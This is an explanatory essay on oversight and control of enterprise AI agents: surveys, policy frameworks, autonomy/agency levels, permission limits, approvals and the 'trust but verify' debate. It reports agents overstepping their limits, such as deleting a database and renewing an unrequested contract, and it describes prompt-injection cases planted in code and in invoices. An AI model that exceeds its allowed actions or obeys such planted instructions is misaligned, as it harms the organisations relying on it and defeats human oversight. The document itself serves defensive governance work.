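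EMA's questions about controls are more useful because they let us compare what companies believe with what they do. Although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, only 33% limited access to what the agents' work required. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. Even minutes can be too slow, since PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. About 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days, so some companies that knew of no incident may have missed one.

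Cequence Security profits if companies worry about this gap, and BCG profits if they are eager to adopt agents. These interests don't make either company's survey wrong, but they are a good reason to check the exact question before using a percentage.

### Written policies, from advice to law

In an early attempt at common rules, published by OpenAI in 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices: check that the agent suits the task, limit its actions and require approval for some, set its default behaviour, make its activity readable, monitor it automatically, make its actions traceable to someone, and keep the ability to interrupt it. They offered these as building blocks for a standard and listed questions to answer before setting one.

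Shavit and colleagues also asked who should answer for the unwanted plane ticket to Japan in their example. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have made all purchases themselves, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. The paper concludes that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. It also warns that someone may be blamed for harm they could not reasonably have prevented.

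On 22 January 2026, Singapore published guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents. The digital ministry (MDDI) called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote it, issued an update on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Under the framework, organisations should limit risks before deployment, keep humans accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. Fintech News Singapore gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that should need a person's approval. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

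IMDA also advises organisations to regularly audit whether human oversight still works, because automation bias becomes a bigger concern as agents improve. Planting known errors among the agent's proposals would test oversight better than counting approvals.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duty of human oversight applies only to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public services. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act doesn't require human approval of every step.

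These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An agent that schedules vans would not usually be high-risk, but one that assigns shifts based on individual employees' behaviour probably would be, because the Act lists that use.

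### Raising autonomy while holding agency down

These policies often discuss how much a person is involved alongside what an agent can do. Safin and Balta (2026) separate the two in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. They use "autonomy" to mean how little a person is involved and "agency" to mean what the agent can perceive and affect through its tools and data, and they divide each into five levels.

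| Level | Autonomy: what the person does | Agency: what the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commands each sub-task | Work with the text it receives |
| 2 | Works back and forth with the agent | Use safe local tools, such as a form checker |
| 3 | Confirms the agent's plan | Read outside sources without changing them |
| 4 | Approves consequential actions | Make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
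| 5 | Watches and can step in | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

An operator can give an agent a lot of autonomy while limiting what it has the power to change, or do the reverse. Safin and Balta describe an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries for staff without anyone approving each one. It has nearly full autonomy, but it can't alter an official record. At the other extreme, an agent may be able to update records and send formal notices, but only when an official orders each step.

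They consider the two together because people have fewer chances to correct an agent's mistakes when its autonomy is high, so it should be able to make fewer serious ones. They sketch curves of equally acceptable combinations but acknowledge that these are qualitative and give no formula. Reading isn't always safe either, because an agent that can read customer files and search the web could irreversibly disclose a name in a search query.

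They also considered a public body that had to send incoming emails, documents and receipts to the right department. The agent could read case records and send emails, but it couldn't change records outside this job. One option was to have an expert approve each item before it went out. As the software that classified the items became more accurate, the designers dropped this checkpoint and sent an item to an expert only if the software's confidence was below a set threshold.

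That rule works better the more reliably confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 items arrive in a day and 30 would go to the wrong department. If the 100 least confident items include 24 of those mistakes, the experts can catch them and miss only six. If confidence is uninformative, those 100 items include about three mistakes, and the experts miss 27. In tests, language-model agents' stated confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were right. This public body used a separate trained classifier, whose confidence its designers can test on old items with known answers. Safin and Balta don't report the classifier's error rate or the threshold.

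Safin and Balta treat these emails as easy to undo, because an employee who receives the wrong item can pass it on. Emails to customers would not be easy to undo, because a customer who receives someone else's medical details can't forget them.

### The levers, one at a time

Operators can set limits in several ways. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, covers most of them and starts with the task. In its example, an agent that processes approved invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to continue its work. The supplier is on the approved list and the price is below the payment limit, so neither check stops the agent. But renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

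A narrower task would be "pay invoices that match an approved order". The agent could still point out that the subscription is about to end, which would be useful if nobody had noticed. An operator can limit what an agent may do without limiting what it may suggest, and so keep many of the benefits of unexpected ideas.

Organisations can also enforce a narrow task by limiting the agent's access. PocketOS's token had no such limits. OpenAI recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials for each task, and putting controls as close as possible to what they protect. For example, the payment system itself should refuse an amount above the limit, even if the agent has misunderstood its instructions. Safin and Balta describe a similar method called tool fencing, in which the tool checks each request and rejects those outside its bounds.

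Approval is most useful for actions that nobody can easily undo. To find them, OpenAI suggests asking what is the most consequential thing an agent can complete before someone or something else makes an independent decision. The operator can work this out from what the agent has access to, without predicting its plan. The approval screen should show the proposed effect, including what would change and where any data or money would go, not just the name of a familiar tool. It also helps to have the agent first prepare a draft, such as a pending payment, that takes effect only when someone releases it.

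Records should connect the person who started a task with the agent, its actions, any approvals and the result. Records from the payment system or database are better evidence than the agent's own account of what it did. Keeping every document the agent reads can create a privacy problem, so OpenAI advises collecting only what investigators need.

With good records, a person can check a sample of finished work. At least part of the sample has to be random, because a manager who inspects only the largest payments learns little about the small ones. If the manager checks 20 delivery records every Friday and finds no failures in 15 weeks, or 300 records, the failure rate is probably below 1%. But if the manager would notice only half of the failures, the most they can conclude is that the rate is probably below about 2%.

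Operators should practise recovery before an emergency. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps. Another service may still hold a valid token after the agent stops, and work already under way may continue after someone revokes a login. OpenAI recommends drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including one in which the agent tries to transfer sensitive data. An operator should also restore a backup to an empty system and time how long that takes. Replit's customer and PocketOS each had to find out during an emergency what they could restore.

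An operator also has to retest the agent when it changes. OpenAI warns that an update can let a read-only connection write data too, and advises keeping any new ability switched off until someone has reviewed it. The IT leaders in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) advise the same caution with a new model.

The last way to set limits is to give an agent more autonomy as it builds a good record. OpenAI describes an "expansion gate", at which a company works out what could go wrong, which actions need approval and what influences the agent before it gives the agent more reach. But a good record often takes too long to build. An operator needs about 3,000 jobs without a failure to conclude that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. At 20 jobs a day, that takes 150 days. At Chevron, according to Connor, model updates arrive "every couple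 of months". After 60 days, the operator would have 1,200 jobs without a failure, enough to conclude only that the rate is probably below about one in 400, and the next model might behave differently.

An operator that discards the record at each model update may never have enough evidence, but one that keeps it is relying partly on the behaviour of a model it no longer uses. One solution is to save several thousand past jobs with known good results and run the new model on them before switching. This is practical for invoices, which a program can check, but much less so for reports that a person has to read.

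### Three tasks

The same company could use these levers quite differently for drafting a report, changing live software and paying suppliers.

| Task | What the agent can reach | What it may do alone | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | Selected files and read-only sources | Search, calculate and write | Publication |
| Changing live software | A copy of the code and test data | Edit, run tests and propose a change | Release to users, changes to live data |
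| Paying suppliers | Orders, delivery records and invoices | Prepare payments, and send those that pass fixed checks | Mismatches, new suppliers, changed bank details |

An agent drafting a report can have high autonomy and low agency. Nobody needs to approve its searches, and the company can throw a bad draft away. The main risk is that someone believes a draft that is wrong. When GPT-6 Astra mistook missing answers for a finding in Epoch AI's test, limits on its access would not have helped, because it had only written something false. A reviewer has to trace the main figures back to their sources and rerun the important calculations. If the report contains legal advice, the reviewer probably has to be a lawyer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's government, contrasts law with software, where programs can check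 the output and errors appear quickly.

Software is a good candidate for autonomy, as long as the agent works on a copy. OpenAI describes an agent that has to fix a bug and finds an instruction in the code to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent might follow it, but the system that stores the code can block both changes, and the agent has no permission to release anything. The mistake may waste an afternoon of work, but the damage doesn't reach users.

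Once a person has approved a change, the company can release it to 1% of users, watch for errors and return to the old version if necessary. After enough of these releases go well, the company might let the agent release small changes by itself. Changes that delete or rewrite live data should still need a person's approval, because returning to the old code won't restore the data.

Paying suppliers has the highest stakes per action, although many payments are routine. Suppose 500 invoices arrive each month, averaging £400. For 460 of them, the order, delivery record and invoice match, the bank account is the one on file, and the amount is below £1,000. A fixed program can confirm these conditions and release the payments the agent has prepared. A person reviews the other 40. At three minutes each, this takes two hours a month instead of the 25 hours needed to review all 500.

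The company needs a limit on the daily total as well as on single payments, because an agent could send fifty payments of £999. The 460 routine payments come to about £8,800 per working day, so a daily limit of £15,000 leaves room for busy days. The manager then knows the most the company could lose in a day without having to predict how the agent might fail. The agent should not be able to edit the orders, delivery records or bank details that the program checks, or it could make a false invoice match.

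Suppliers may soon use agents too. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those in which one organisation controls every agent, those in which several organisations share rules, and those with no common authority. A buyer can stop its own agent and revoke its access, but it can't inspect or stop a supplier's. If the two agents negotiate a price, the buyer's best protection may be to treat any new terms as a proposal until a person accepts them.

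### The dispute over "trust but verify"

People who favour "trust but verify" argue that approving every step destroys much of the benefit of an agent. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI* warns that too much supervision can cancel the advantages of autonomy, while too little exposes the company to risk. Suppose a job takes 125 tool calls, one of them irreversible, and each approval takes 20 seconds. Approving every call takes about 42 minutes, compared with 20 seconds for approving only the irreversible one. Someone who has just approved 90 harmless calls may also not read the dangerous one.

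Anthropic opposes rules that would require approval for each step an agent takes. It sells agents and would lose from such rules. Its users already accept nearly every permission prompt. In a 2025 survey for Dataiku, only 19% of senior data executives said they always required agents to show their work before approval.

*How Can You Trust Agentic AI?*, written for the consultancy Booz Allen (Lebert, Nguyen and Sanghvi, 2026), starts from the rule "never trust, always verify". The rule comes from zero trust, an approach to computer security in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the company's own network. The article recommends giving agents as little access as possible and designing the surrounding system as if an attacker had already got in. In *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust*, Mannix (2026) similarly calls on risk managers in finance to take a more adversarial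 approach.

Much of this disagreement is about wording. Lebert and colleagues also recommend starting with low-risk uses, keeping people at checkpoints for risky or ambiguous actions, and expanding as confidence grows. They write that "autonomy is earned" and that trust grows over time. A supporter of "trust but verify" could accept all of that, and the arrangement for paying suppliers would satisfy both camps. One camp uses "trust" to mean letting an agent work without approval at each step, while the other uses it to mean relying on the agent to behave well, which few people on either side recommend.

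"Verify" is also ambiguous, and here the ambiguity matters more. Zero trust mainly checks who is making a request and whether they have permission. An agent with a valid login and permission to pay may still pay for goods that never arrived, so someone still has to verify the result. Lebert and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that audit agents, running on different models, repeat sensitive operations and report discrepancies. This could catch many errors, though tests have found that models from different companies sometimes make the same mistake.

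The two sides disagree about whether an agent with a good record should be checked less. Advocates of "never trust" can argue that a record from ordinary work reveals little about how an agent will respond to an attack. An agent may process 1,000 honest invoices correctly, but that doesn't show what it will do with one containing hidden text that tells it to change the supplier's bank details. Supporters of "trust but verify" can answer that if a good record never loosens the checks, the company will pay for the same checks forever, and reviewers who hardly ever find anything will stop looking.

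Both replies seem right, but one concerns how much of an agent's work people review and the other concerns what the agent is allowed to do. A good record is a sensible reason to review fewer routine results, because it is evidence about ordinary errors. It is a much weaker reason to let an agent change bank details, since one successful attack could cost more than years of approvals.

Both slogans assume that someone can verify the agent's work. Passi and Singh of Data & Society object that companies often make users answerable for that work without giving them the means to check it. An accounts clerk who has to approve 40 payments from one-line descriptions is in that position, and the clerk's name will be on the record if a payment turns out to be fraudulent.

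Defenders of human accountability can reply that if nobody answers for an agent's mistakes, nobody has much reason to prevent them. OpenAI's guide and Singapore's framework both place responsibility on the deploying organisation, which can decline to use an agent for work it can't check. That is a good reason to hold the company accountable, but not the clerk, who chose neither the agent nor the number of approvals. The EU's requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority comes closer to protecting the clerk, but it covers only high-risk systems. For other work, the clerk depends on the company choosing to provide the order and the delivery record, allow enough time to read them, and accept a refusal.
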